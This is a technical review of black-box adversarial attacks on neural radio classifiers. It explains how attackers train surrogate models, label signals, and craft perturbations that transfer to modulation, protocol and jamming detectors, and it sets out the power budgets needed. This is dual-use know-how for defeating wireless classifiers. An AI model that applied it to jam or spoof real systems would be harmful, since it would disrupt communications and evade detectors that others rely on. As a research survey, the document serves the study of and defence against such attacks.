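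Classifying ten power readings into two labels is much easier than modulation recognition. The attack is also ordinary jamming, in which the neural network only decides when to transmit. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues later trained a surrogate on a target's visible behaviour and used it to craft perturbations. Kim and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how much the attacker's channel differed from the target's.

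### Labels without the target

An attacker with good reception can identify the modulation itself, either with statistical tests that predate neural networks or by demodulating the signal and checking that the result makes sense. Its labels can be more accurate than the target's because the target judges each 128-sample window alone, while the attacker can study a recording of thousands of symbols and give every window in it the same label. Windows from a pause in the audio, where WBFM and AM-DSB look the same, would still get the right label. An attacker who instead labels each window separately with an existing classifier loses this advantage and copies that classifier's errors.

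An attacker that transmits the signals itself does not need to analyze them. In the device-identification attacks by Ma and colleagues, the attacker trains its surrogate on its own devices, so it knows which one sent each packet. Their hardest test combined unfamiliar devices, a different architecture, a time gap between training and attack, and the need to act in real time. A universal perturbation still made a CNN misidentify 81.7% of packets.

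*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to protect the owner of a Wi-Fi router. The router acts as the attacker, altering the known opening part of its packets to stop a snooping device from using changes in the channel to identify what people in the room are doing. "Zero-knowledge" means that the attack requires no information about the snooping device's network, window length or sampling rate. It still needs a surrogate, which is trained on earlier channel measurements of the same activities with true labels. In real transmissions, the attack succeeded more than half the time at a PSR of -4 dB, where the perturbation had about 40% of the signal's power, and 99.7% of packets still arrived.

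Most surrogates for modulation classifiers are trained on public datasets, which come with labels. The attacker described in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* learns from the target's outputs, but the experiments used eleven surrogate architectures, from VT-CNN2 to ResNet101, trained on the labelled training data of RML2016.10a and RML2018.01A. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports good transfer from two small transformers, with about 103,000 and 802,000 weights, on 1,000 windows of RadioML data. Neither experiment has the attacker obtain labels from an uncooperative target.

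Simulation can replace the dataset if the attacker knows enough about the system. Ho and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the communication configuration and the type of channel. The attacker can then build substitute systems, each with a transmitter and receiver, and knows every label because it generates every message. However, Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning*, warned that simulated data typically lacks fidelity because nobody can reliably model all the effects of channels and radio hardware. They also found too few public recordings of real signals to cover the variety of situations.

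Work on images suggests that an attacker can build a surrogate without most of the labels. In *SemiAdv* (2024), the target labels a few raw images, and the attacker extends those labels to a larger unlabelled collection by semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together. The attacker sends each image to the target only once, so the queries look like normal use. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) uses no queries and trains surrogates on a small auxiliary set of images, partly by having them reconstruct images, which requires no labels. Both approaches would suit radio, where unlabelled signals are plentiful.

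The closest radio example is *CITADEL* (2026), which describes a Wi-Fi jamming detector and tests it with attacks built on four surrogate models. One surrogate was a variational autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and so needs no class labels. The simulated attacker had data from the same distribution as the detector's, which a real attacker would have to collect. Even attacks built on the strongest surrogate, an ensemble of three classifiers trained on labelled data, evaded the detector only 0.37% of the time on average.

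### What wrong labels do

The damage from labelling errors depends on their pattern. If mistakes replace a fraction $q$ of the labels with one of the other ten modulations, chosen at random, the correct label remains the most common one for each type of signal as long as $1 - q > q/10$, which holds until about 91% of labels are wrong. With unlimited data, the surrogate could therefore learn the right boundaries. An attacker with a few hundred windows can tolerate far fewer errors, because a large network can memorise them.

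Consistent labelling mistakes do more harm than random ones. If the attacker always labels 64-QAM as 16-QAM, the surrogate learns no boundary between them, so the attacker cannot use its gradient to push a signal from one class to the other. More data labelled in the same way does not help. But if the target confuses the two modulations in the same way, the attacker should keep these labels, because the surrogate is meant to imitate the target, including its mistakes.

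A target can also plant wrong labels on purpose. To defend against a jammer they had designed, Erpek and colleagues had the transmitter occasionally send on a busy channel or stay silent on an idle one. It did this in the slots where its classifier was most certain, because wrong labels there mislead the jammer most. Throughput under jamming rose from 0.050 to 0.216 packets per slot, still far below the 0.766 achieved without a jammer. Too many wrong actions waste the channel, so the transmitter adjusts their number according to its throughput. The defence would not work against an attacker who trains the surrogate on public data, because that attacker never learns from the target's behaviour.

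### Two black-box attacks on modulation classifiers

Usama and colleagues used the simplest version of this method in 2019. Their attacker trains a fully connected network, without convolutional or recurrent layers, on the target's labels for 10% of the RML2016.10a test examples, with no Jacobian augmentation. The attacker then runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on that network and sends the target the perturbed windows that fooled it. They report a 60% performance drop on both of their targets, a CNN and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network).

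That figure could mean 60 percentage points or 60% of the original accuracy. A 60-point fall averaged over all noise levels is unlikely, since classifiers on this dataset start at about 60% accuracy. The text also doesn't give the power of the perturbations. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation but does not guarantee one below a fixed limit, so the drop could reflect either good transfer or strong interference. Still, the experiment shows that a surrogate trained only on the target's outputs, with a very different architecture, can produce signals that lower the target's accuracy.

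In 2020, Lin and colleagues gave more detail on an attack against a modified VT-CNN2 trained on RML2016.10a. The attacker gathered a small set of signal windows, had the target label them, trained a surrogate and enlarged the set by Jacobian augmentation, as Papernot and colleagues did. The surrogate was a CNN with a different design, which they chose to suit modulated signals. They relied on Papernot's finding that the choice of architecture has little effect on transfer. They then ran FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM on the surrogate and added the perturbations directly to the target's input.

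Lin and colleagues compared the four methods at SNRs of 10 dB and -8 dB. When the attacker had the target's weights, accuracy fell steeply as the perturbation grew and then levelled off. When the perturbations came from the surrogate, accuracy fell slowly, and the attack was weaker than the white-box attack at both SNRs.

The ranking of the methods also changed. In the white-box attacks, the three iterative methods (BIM, PGD and MIM) left the target with about 10% lower accuracy than FGSM did, on average. Through the surrogate at 10 dB, FGSM did about as well as MIM, and both beat BIM and PGD by a margin that grew with the perturbation. Lin and colleagues argue that BIM and PGD fit the surrogate too closely. Both recompute the gradient after every small step, which improves the perturbation when they use the target's own weights. On a surrogate, the later steps increasingly follow details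 that the target does not share. FGSM takes a single step, so it cannot adapt to those details. MIM takes many steps, but they think the momentum that steadies its direction also preserves transfer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

All four methods did about equally well at -8 dB because the target was already wrong so often without an attack that its accuracy could not fall much further.

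Lin and colleagues were least satisfied with the results at low power. With the target's weights, an attacker could halve its accuracy, or nearly so, at $\epsilon = 0.001$, but the surrogate's perturbations had little effect at that level, especially in heavy noise. At $\epsilon = 0.002$, four times the power, FGSM and MIM were more effective than BIM and PGD above 0 dB. But the plotted waveforms showed small peaks and distortions, and they wanted a perturbation that a person could not see. They treated 0.002 as sufficient and anything larger as too easy to detect, so they could not make up for the surrogate's weakness with more power. They concluded that Papernot's algorithm had "no room for improvement" under that limit and suggested trying other black-box methods.

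A visual limit on perturbations is questionable for radio because the target's receiver does not process waveforms visually. A limit relative to the noise, like that of Sadeghi and Larsson, would have been more informative. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Usama and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise of equal power, so neither study shows how much of the drop in accuracy came from the surrogate's gradients.

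### Does the surrogate have to be accurate?

Papernot and colleagues argue, and Lin and colleagues agree, that a surrogate should imitate the target's decision boundaries, the places where its label changes, and need not classify well. The main evidence is the MetaMind experiment, in which the target was 94.97% accurate. A surrogate built from an initial 150 images reached 81% accuracy, and another, built from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67%. The target misclassified 84% of the perturbed images made with the first surrogate and 79% of those made with the second. On traffic signs, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two surrogates with 71%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy does not correlate strongly with transfer.

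In Papernot and colleagues' own data on architectures, however, more accurate surrogates tended to transfer better. Across nine surrogates trained from the same 150 images, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is 0.88, or 0.81 without the surrogate that copied the target's architecture. Adversarial examples from the three least accurate surrogates (69% to 71%) transferred 43% to 54% of the time, compared with 76% for the most accurate (83%). The sample is small, and removing the convolutional layers, which Papernot and colleagues identified as the most harmful change, probably lowered both accuracy and transfer. Still, the claim holds only in a weaker form. A surrogate can be much less accurate than the target and remain useful, but among similar surrogates the more accurate ones tend to transfer better.

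The spread from 43% to 76% also suggests that the choice of architecture matters. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls that choice fundamental to success, but it covers attackers who want a working copy of a network, which is harder than finding a perturbation that transfers to the target.

Transfer rates also depend on perturbation strength. For one of Papernot's surrogates, 22% of perturbed digits transferred at $\epsilon = 0.25$ and 85% at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 0.5 changes an image a great deal, so a high transfer rate at that strength is weak evidence that the surrogate has copied the target's decision boundary.

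Accuracy and imitation are easier to tell apart in modulation classification than in digit recognition, where a target that is right 95% of the time agrees with the truth almost everywhere. If a surrogate gave the same answer on every window as a target with 58.6% average accuracy, it would imitate the target perfectly on those windows but be only 58.6% accurate. Its agreement with the target would therefore be a much better measure of its quality than its accuracy. An attacker can only check that agreement if it can see the target's answers, so one who trains on public data has to rely on accuracy and hope that an accurate surrogate also agrees with the target.

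The boundary explanation does not easily account for the result from Ma and colleagues. Their surrogate had learned to distinguish the attacker's own devices, so it could not have copied the boundaries between the target's devices, but its universal perturbation still worked. Something more general must have transferred, perhaps a sensitivity to certain features of the radio protocol that any network trained on that protocol acquires.

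A surrogate that imitates the target more closely produces stronger attacks, at least in speech recognition. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests a defence that trains a speech recogniser to resist transferred attacks, and measures attacks by the word error rate they cause. Perturbations from a surrogate trained on public recordings caused error rates of 41% to 49%, depending on the model and language. A surrogate trained with the target's own private data and procedure, differing only in its random seed, added about 4.5 points. This surrogate is comparable to Zhang and colleagues' level A1. An attacker with the target's actual weights gained another 8 to 9 points.

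The low transfer rate in the *CITADEL* experiments is weak evidence that an attacker needs more than data from the right distribution, because the white-box attack on the same detector did hardly better. It reached 0.57% evasion on the type of jamming where it worked best, which left almost nothing to transfer. The method of crafting perturbations also made a large difference. When the developers trained a generator called Magmaw against surrogates with data from the same distribution, it got 57.9% of one type of jamming past the detector at the largest perturbation they allowed. Most of these evasions happened because the detector's lightweight first stage did not pass suspicious windows on for closer inspection. The developers argue that this does not count as a breach, because jamming strong enough to disrupt the link would still show up in the second stage.

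## Why a perturbation transfers from one classifier to another

Transfer is the effect that a perturbation crafted on one classifier has on another. A surrogate model is useful only if a perturbation computed from its weights also fools a network with different weights. Ma and colleagues' result suggests that transfer does not require the surrogate to have copied the target's decision boundaries.

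### What counts as transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the target's loss on the perturbed input:

$$T = L(x + \hat{r},\, y)$$

Here $L$ is the target's loss, $y$ is the true label, and $\hat{r}$ is a perturbation that the attacker computed from the surrogate. Most experiments count changed labels instead, which needs more care because a plain count of errors includes those the attack didn't cause. For example, a modulation classifier that averages 58.6% accuracy on RML2016.10a gets 41.4% of the windows wrong without an attack.

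In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues avoid this by keeping only inputs that both classifiers label correctly when unperturbed and whose perturbed version fools the surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of these inputs whose perturbed version also fools the target.

Even a filtered rate mixes transfer with general weakness, because an input close to the target's boundary may change label under almost any disturbance. Demontis and colleagues found an extreme case in random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. Small perturbations computed on most of their surrogates fooled the forests. One tree labelled an image "8" whenever a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random noise of the same size would probably have had the same effect, so a high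 transfer rate here is little evidence about the surrogate.

The remedy is to add equal-power noise to the same filtered windows. If the perturbation fools the target on 50% of them and the noise fools it on 40%, the surrogate's gradients account for only 10 percentage points.

### The angle between two gradients

Write $g$ for the gradient of the target's loss at the window $x$, and $\hat{g}$ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same window. For a small perturbation $r$, the target's loss rises by about $r \cdot g$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The attacker can't see $g$, so it uses $\hat{g}$. With the length of $r$ fixed at $\epsilon$, the surrogate's loss rises most when $r$ points along $\hat{g}$:

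$$\hat{r} = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat{g}}{\|\hat{g}\|_2}$$

Putting this into the target's loss gives

$$\Delta L \approx \hat{r} \cdot g = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker uses $g$ itself and raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. The transferred attack therefore achieves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the white-box effect, as Demontis and colleagues showed.

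The formula also separates transfer from the target's general weakness. The gradient length $\|g\|_2$ depends only on the target, and a target with large gradients is easy to fool whatever surrogate the attacker trains. The choice of surrogate can change only the cosine, which depends on both classifiers. An attacker can't compute the cosine without the target's weights.

The attacker can make up for a large angle $\theta$ by transmitting more power. Matching the white-box effect takes a perturbation $1/\cos\theta$ times as long. Power is proportional to the square of length, so the extra power in decibels is $-20\log_{10}\cos\theta$. The table lists the extra power for a window of 128 I/Q pairs, or 256 numbers.

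| Cosine | Angle | Share of the white-box rise in loss | Extra power to match white-box | Advantage over a typical random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 0 dB | 24 dB |
| 0.5 | 60° | 50% | 6 dB | 18 dB |
| 0.25 | 76° | 25% | 12 dB | 12 dB |
| 1/16 | 86° | 6% | 24 dB | 0 dB |

The last row follows from the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this cosine has mean zero and variance $1/H$ in $H$ dimensions, so for 256 numbers its typical size is 1/16. Half of all random directions have a negative cosine and lower the loss, and more power lowers it further. The 24 dB is therefore the extra power needed when a random direction happens to have a positive cosine.

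Large cosines rarely arise by chance. Gupta and colleagues' bound puts the probability that a random direction in 256 dimensions has a cosine of at least 0.25, in absolute value, with a fixed direction below 0.07%. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.25 therefore almost certainly has something in common with the target, even if it is a poor substitute for white-box access.

FGSM limits the largest change to any one input number instead of the perturbation's total length, so a similar ratio replaces the cosine. Suppose the two gradients have the same sign on a share $p$ of the input numbers, weighting each number by the size of its entry in $g$. FGSM on the surrogate then achieves $2p - 1$ of the white-box effect. Agreement on 75% gives 0.5, and agreement on 50%, the level expected from random signs, gives 0.

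Demontis and colleagues tested how the cosine between the target's and surrogate's gradients relates to transfer, using images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the target and surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images, made no queries, and tried six kinds of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version. When the gradients were better aligned, the two classifiers' perturbations tended to be more similar, and the transferred attack tended to come closer to the white-box error rate. Both correlations were statistically significant. The pattern held on a second task, detecting Android malware.

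### Where the linear account fails

The derivation assumes that the target's loss is linear near $x$. Demontis and colleagues expect this to hold for small perturbations, and for larger ones only if the classifier has little curvature. The table is therefore a guide to weak perturbations and probably overstates the effect of strong ones, as suggested by the 8 dB advantage over noise that Flowers and colleagues measured.

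Raising the target's loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong label. The perturbation has to move the window across the target's decision boundary, which lies in a slightly different place from the surrogate's. For neural networks trained on digits, Tramèr and colleagues found that the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 units away on average in the attack direction, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, such as DeepFool, stops just past the surrogate's boundary and fools the target only when the target's boundary is nearer. Going about 20% further, which takes 1.6 dB more power, would cross both on average. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in a wrong label.

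Demontis and colleagues found that attacks that corrupt training data sometimes work better when computed on a surrogate than on the target's own weights, and they note reports of the same for perturbations. The cosine alone can't explain this, because it can't exceed 1. Their explanation is that an attacker maximizing a rugged loss gets stuck at a poor local maximum, which a smoother surrogate helps it avoid.

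Tramèr and colleagues provide the opposite case, an attack that followed the surrogate too closely. Many networks are piecewise linear, and they searched for perturbations that kept each input within the same linear piece of the surrogate. The search succeeded on 93% of digits, but only 17% of the resulting perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for a single gradient step.

### Why two gradients would agree

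The cosine measures agreement between two networks but doesn't explain it. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with an early explanation, that networks behave almost linearly and different networks learn similar functions. If so, the direction of a perturbation matters much more than the exact point it reaches.

Demontis and colleagues add that simple surrogates agree with more targets. A strongly regularised classifier, one whose training penalises large weights, learns a smoother function that changes less when the training data change. Perturbations made on their simple surrogates transferred better than those made on complex surrogates of the same kind, and the difference was statistically significant. This comparison is valid only within one kind of classifier. Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth barely reduced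 transfer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) describes two other results that link smoothness to transfer. Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that a rough loss surface harms transfer, and Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that smoothness and gradient similarity together set a lower bound on transfer. Lin and colleagues' finding that single-step FGSM transferred better than BIM and PGD on radio signals is also consistent with this link.

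Tramèr and colleagues asked how many different directions fool both networks. Their method rests on a small lemma. If $k$ directions are all at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with the gradient add up to at most 1. If each needs a cosine of at least $\alpha$ to fool the classifier, then

$$k \leq \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

and it is always possible to find that many, up to the number of inputs. An attacker whose budget is 6 dB above the white-box minimum needs a cosine of 0.5 and has 4 independent directions to choose from. At 12 dB it has 16, and at 24 dB all 256.

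On digit images, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions for a small fully connected network, about 25 of which also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the 44 fooled the small network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. For two convolutional networks, they found only 15 directions, 2 of which transferred, but mixtures still fooled the target network 63% of the time.

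Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) still cite the 25-dimensional space, but the figure deserves some caution. By the lemma, the number of directions grows with the square of the perturbation's length, and the perturbations here were about three times as long as the distance to the boundary that Tramèr and colleagues measured for a similar network. Later evidence is limited. *PubDef* (2023) generated 264 adversarial versions of an image and found some evidence that they lay in a low-dimensional space, but its source networks had been trained to resist attacks. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) assumes that a shared subspace exists and designs its attack on three-dimensional shapes around it.

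*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the shared subspace to the data. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful for predicting the label if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive under the worst perturbation the attacker is allowed. Some features are useful but not robust. Training leads a network to use anything that predicts the label, so separately trained networks are likely to learn the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features fools them all.

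In their main experiment, they chose a new class at random for each photograph and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign that class. They then relabelled the photographs to match, so to a person the labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as ships. A new network trained on these photographs still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The perturbations must have contained patterns that really do predict the classes, because the new network had nothing else useful to learn from.

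This is the best evidence that transfer has a cause outside the networks, but it does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Nakkiran built adversarial examples that exploit no useful features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also argues that robust and fragile features are entangled, so they are harder to separate than their definitions suggest.

If shared features cause transfer, then transfer should fail when two classifiers can solve a task using different features. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a linear and a quadratic classifier trained to tell images of 3s from 7s. At first, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in each image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and matching signs in the 7s. Only the quadratic classifier can use this difference, because it can multiply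 the two pixels together. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

### The dispute over flat regions

Another idea is that transfer depends on the shape of the surrogate's loss surface around the perturbed input. If the target's loss surface is similar but slightly shifted, an input at a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may have low loss on the target, while an input on a broad plateau will probably still have high loss. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reported experiments in which seeking plateaus improved transfer, but noted that the link lacked a theoretical analysis.

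Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, bounded the change in loss when a perturbed input moves from surrogate to target. The bound adds up the difference between the two networks on unperturbed inputs, the steepness of the surrogate at the perturbed input, and its curvature there. The slope can be zero where the curvature is high, as at the tip of a spike. The paper concludes that flatness alone does not guarantee transfer, because the difference between the networks remains however flat the surrogate is.

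Papers from 2025 mostly agree that flatness helps but disagree about how to measure it and what else is necessary. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove a bound in which flatness has to come with a small gap between the surrogates and the target. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) argues that the usual method, which optimizes the loss at the worst nearby point, doesn't effectively flatten the loss surface. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) warns that the loss also has to be high across the flat region, or the attack is too weak to fool a classifier.

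Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe small flat patches surrounded by steep drops, which mislead methods that check only the nearby gradients. Their attack combines two measures of flatness, and it beat six others on photographs. Perturbations crafted on one convolutional network fooled six other convolutional networks 88% to 95% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, only 57% of the time. An older flatness method fooled the transformer 24% of the time. Better flatness evidently helps a lot, but it doesn't close the gap between architectures. Flatness explains why one perturbation from a given surrogate transfers better than another, but not why two networks share weaknesses.

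### Signals that people designed

Most of this evidence comes from images and malware. In radio, people designed the classes and specified exactly how they differ, so some useful features are known in advance, such as the number and position of the constellation points. Any accurate classifier has to use at least some of these features, so two networks very likely have features in common, which favours the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

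Some constellations also contain others. The two phases of BPSK are among the four of QPSK, which are among the eight of 8PSK, and the inner sixteen points of 64-QAM form a 16-QAM grid. A window in RML2016.10a holds only 8 to 16 symbols. With eight symbols, one QPSK window in 128 uses just two opposite phases, and no classifier could tell it from real BPSK.

Nesting means that a modest perturbation can change what the signal is. Shifting every symbol of a 16-QAM signal to the nearest point on a 64-QAM grid of the same average power takes a PSR of about -14 dB. In low noise, the best possible classifier would then have to label the signal 64-QAM. This perturbation requires knowing the symbols but needs no surrogate, and it would "transfer" to every good classifier because it changes the evidence they all use.

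Published attacks succeed with less power than that. PGD at -20 dB, about a quarter as much, removed nearly half of the accuracy of Maroto and colleagues' VT-CNN2 variant. Noise had already made some of the newly misclassified windows ambiguous. On the others, the network must rely on features that are easier to disturb than the constellation.

Whether two networks depend on the same fragile features is less certain. Ma and colleagues' result suggests that they do, at least among networks trained on one radio protocol. But Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks did not transfer directly between networks fed I/Q samples and networks fed the signal's frequency components. The two inputs carry the same information, because the Fourier transform that links them is reversible, so the features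 a network learns evidently depend on the form of its input as well as on the data.

Other parts of the image theories apply poorly to radio signals. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, shifting inputs along the difference between the average members of two classes fools many kinds of classifier at once. On images of the digits 3 and 7, this cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99% to 43%. For BPSK, QPSK and the QAM schemes, the symbols are equally likely and the constellations are symmetric, so the average window is close to zero for every class and the difference between averages gives no useful direction. Fan and colleagues expect surrogate and target to differ only modestly on clean inputs because both classify them well, a condition that modulation classifiers with a 40% error rate don't meet. In *Enhancing Adversarial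 Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) attribute weak transfer to image networks attending to different parts of an object, such as one to a snake's belly and another to its head and tail. A radio window has no such parts, because every symbol carries the same kind of evidence.

### Aiming for a particular wrong label

Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, transfer much worse than untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. With eleven modulations, an untargeted attack needs only one of the ten wrong labels to score higher than the true one, while a targeted attack needs the chosen label to score higher than all ten others.

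Transfer breaks targeted attacks before untargeted ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the surrogate and target both give a 16-QAM window a score of 5 for 16-QAM, 4.2 for 64-QAM and 1 for QPSK. The attacker wants QPSK and finds a perturbation that adds 5 to the QPSK score and subtracts 2 from the 16-QAM score. On the surrogate, QPSK wins with 6. On the target the effect is half as strong, as it would be with a gradient cosine similarity of 0.5, so QPSK reaches 3.5, 16-QAM falls to 4, and 64-QAM wins with 4.2. A perturbation that has a weaker effect on the target tends to move the window into a neighbouring class like this, which is an error but not the one the attacker wanted.

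An untargeted attacker only has to damage the features that serve as evidence for the true class, and can do so in many ways. A targeted attacker has to add features that the target classifier recognises as evidence for another class. With eleven modulations, there are ten wrong labels, so if errors fell among them at random, one in ten would match the attacker's choice. A targeted success rate therefore means little unless it clearly exceeds a tenth of the untargeted rate.

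Targeted attacks can transfer between similar networks. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of one image network that differed only in their random seeds, and crafted universal perturbations to turn one chosen class into another. The perturbations succeeded on the other copies about as often as on the network they were crafted for, or slightly less often. Larger perturbations strengthened the attack on the original network without improving transfer, so an attacker can't count on more power to make a targeted attack transfer better.

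The difficulty should also depend on which label the attacker wants. For example, QPSK's four phases are a subset of 8PSK's eight, so QPSK is easier to turn into 8PSK than the reverse. In low noise, moving one symbol by 45 degrees in an eight-symbol QPSK window rules out QPSK and leaves 8PSK, at a PSR of about -11 dB. Turning an 8PSK window into QPSK means moving about three symbols on average, even with the most convenient choice of four phases, and so takes about three times the power. AM-SSB is probably the hardest label to force on RML2016.10a, because its windows contain only noise and a perturbation that imitated them would have to mask the signal.

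## Transfer between classifier families

The cosine formula predicts that a transferred attack keeps less of its white-box effect as the gradients of the two networks diverge. It doesn't give the fraction kept for a real pair of signal classifiers. In experiments, that fraction has ranged from almost none to almost all.

### Reducing the attacker's knowledge

Zhang and colleagues ran the most controlled test, keeping the target fixed while reducing the attacker's knowledge step by step. The target is a recurrent network that labels windows of 512 samples as Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G. Without an attack, it correctly classifies about 91% of simulated signals at an SNR of 15 dB. They attacked it with FGSM at a PSR of -12.1 dB, which gives the perturbation about 6% of the signal's power, and with DeepFool, which has no power setting and stops once the surrogate's label changes. The table gives the target's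 accuracy under attack.

| Surrogate | FGSM | DeepFool | PSR of DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 12.8% | 8.1% | -12.1 dB |
| A1: same design, new random seed | 19.7% | 38.4% | -11.2 dB |
| A2: unit counts of two layers swapped | 34.8% | 61.9% | -11.4 dB |
| A3: one recurrent layer fewer | 35.6% | 58.0% | -10.2 dB |
| A4: a convolutional network | 48.4% | 77.0% | -20.0 dB |

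FGSM perturbations from the A2 and A3 surrogates reduced the target's accuracy to about one third, the rate expected from random guessing among three labels. Perturbations from the A4 surrogate, which belongs to a different family, still lowered the target's accuracy by 43 points, a little over half of the 78-point drop from the white-box attack.

DeepFool is stronger than FGSM when the attacker has the target's weights and much weaker when the attacker doesn't. Changing only the random seed reduced DeepFool's damage from 83 points to 53 and FGSM's from 78 to 71. Zhang and colleagues point out that DeepFool pushes a signal toward the label with the nearest boundary, which may be a different label in the surrogate than in the target. DeepFool used slightly more power than FGSM at A2 and A3, so lack of power can't explain its weaker results there.

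The A4 figures for DeepFool and FGSM are not comparable, because DeepFool used only about a sixth of FGSM's power there. It stopped early because the convolutional surrogate's decision boundary lay close to the signals. This fits the same study's finding that the convolutional network was the most accurate of the four protocol classifiers without an attack, at 97%, but the least accurate under white-box FGSM once $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.1.

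Some features of the experiment probably inflate transfer. Zhang and colleagues cut the windows by sliding along the waveform one sample at a time, so neighbouring windows share 511 of their 512 samples. They also gave each protocol a single modulation (BPSK for Wi-Fi, 64-QAM for LTE and QPSK for 5G), so any network could tell the protocols apart by modulation alone. Each row of the table comes from a single surrogate, so the order of A2 and A3, which differs between the two attacks, means little.

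Zhang and colleagues also reversed the roles and made the convolutional network the target. The details of the surrogate's layers mattered more for this target than for the recurrent one. Training the surrogate on differently received signals (the Atr case) mattered less, and the attack came close to A1. Against the recurrent target, the Atr attack behaved like A2 and A3 but gained little from extra power once $\epsilon$ passed 0.15.

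### The same levels on modulation

The modulation experiment attacked VT-CNN2, a convolutional network, on RML2016.10a. At an SNR of 16 dB, the target was about 80% accurate without an attack. White-box DeepFool cut its accuracy to 17.3%. DeepFool perturbations made on surrogate models cut it to 43.7% with A1, 46.6% with A2, 47.2% with A3 and 63.2% with A4, which is a recurrent network.

The perturbation power varied here too, from a PSR of -15.7 dB at A1 to -8.3 dB at A3. The A3 perturbation therefore had more than five times the power of the A1 perturbation but did slightly less damage. The power at A4 was close to that at A1, so the gap of about 20 points between them is mostly due to using the wrong classifier family.

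FGSM again depended less on the details. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of about -16 dB on these signals, the A1 and A2 attacks came close to the white-box attack at every noise level, but A3 and A4 did not. PGD showed the same pattern.

Even the weakest attack in this experiment, DeepFool with a recurrent surrogate, lowered VT-CNN2's accuracy by about 15 points more than noise of similar power. This is good evidence that perturbations can transfer from a recurrent to a convolutional modulation classifier if the attacker has the target's training data.

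### Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers

Zhang and colleagues tested no transformers, but a larger comparison from radar does include them. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained nine networks to recognise the type of jamming a radar is receiving, such as a cluster of false echoes or a sweeping noise signal. There are ten classes, six simple and four combined. Because the classes are types of jamming, the results apply to modulation classifiers only by analogy, although the input is similar, with windows of 2,000 I/Q samples.

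Of the nine networks, four are convolutional, three are recurrent and two are transformers. Without an attack, all of them classify more than 98% of the test signals correctly, and six make no errors. Almost every error under attack is therefore due to the perturbation, which is not true of classifiers on RML2016.10a.

Xing and colleagues crafted perturbations on each of nine networks and tested them on the other eight. With MIM, which they call MI-FGSM, the perturbations fooled the network they were made on 93% of the time and the other networks 44% of the time.

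| Surrogate | Convolutional target | Recurrent target | Transformer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | – | 47.4% | 20.3% |
| Recurrent | 44.3% | – | 26.7% |
| Transformer | 45.8% | 55.0% | – |

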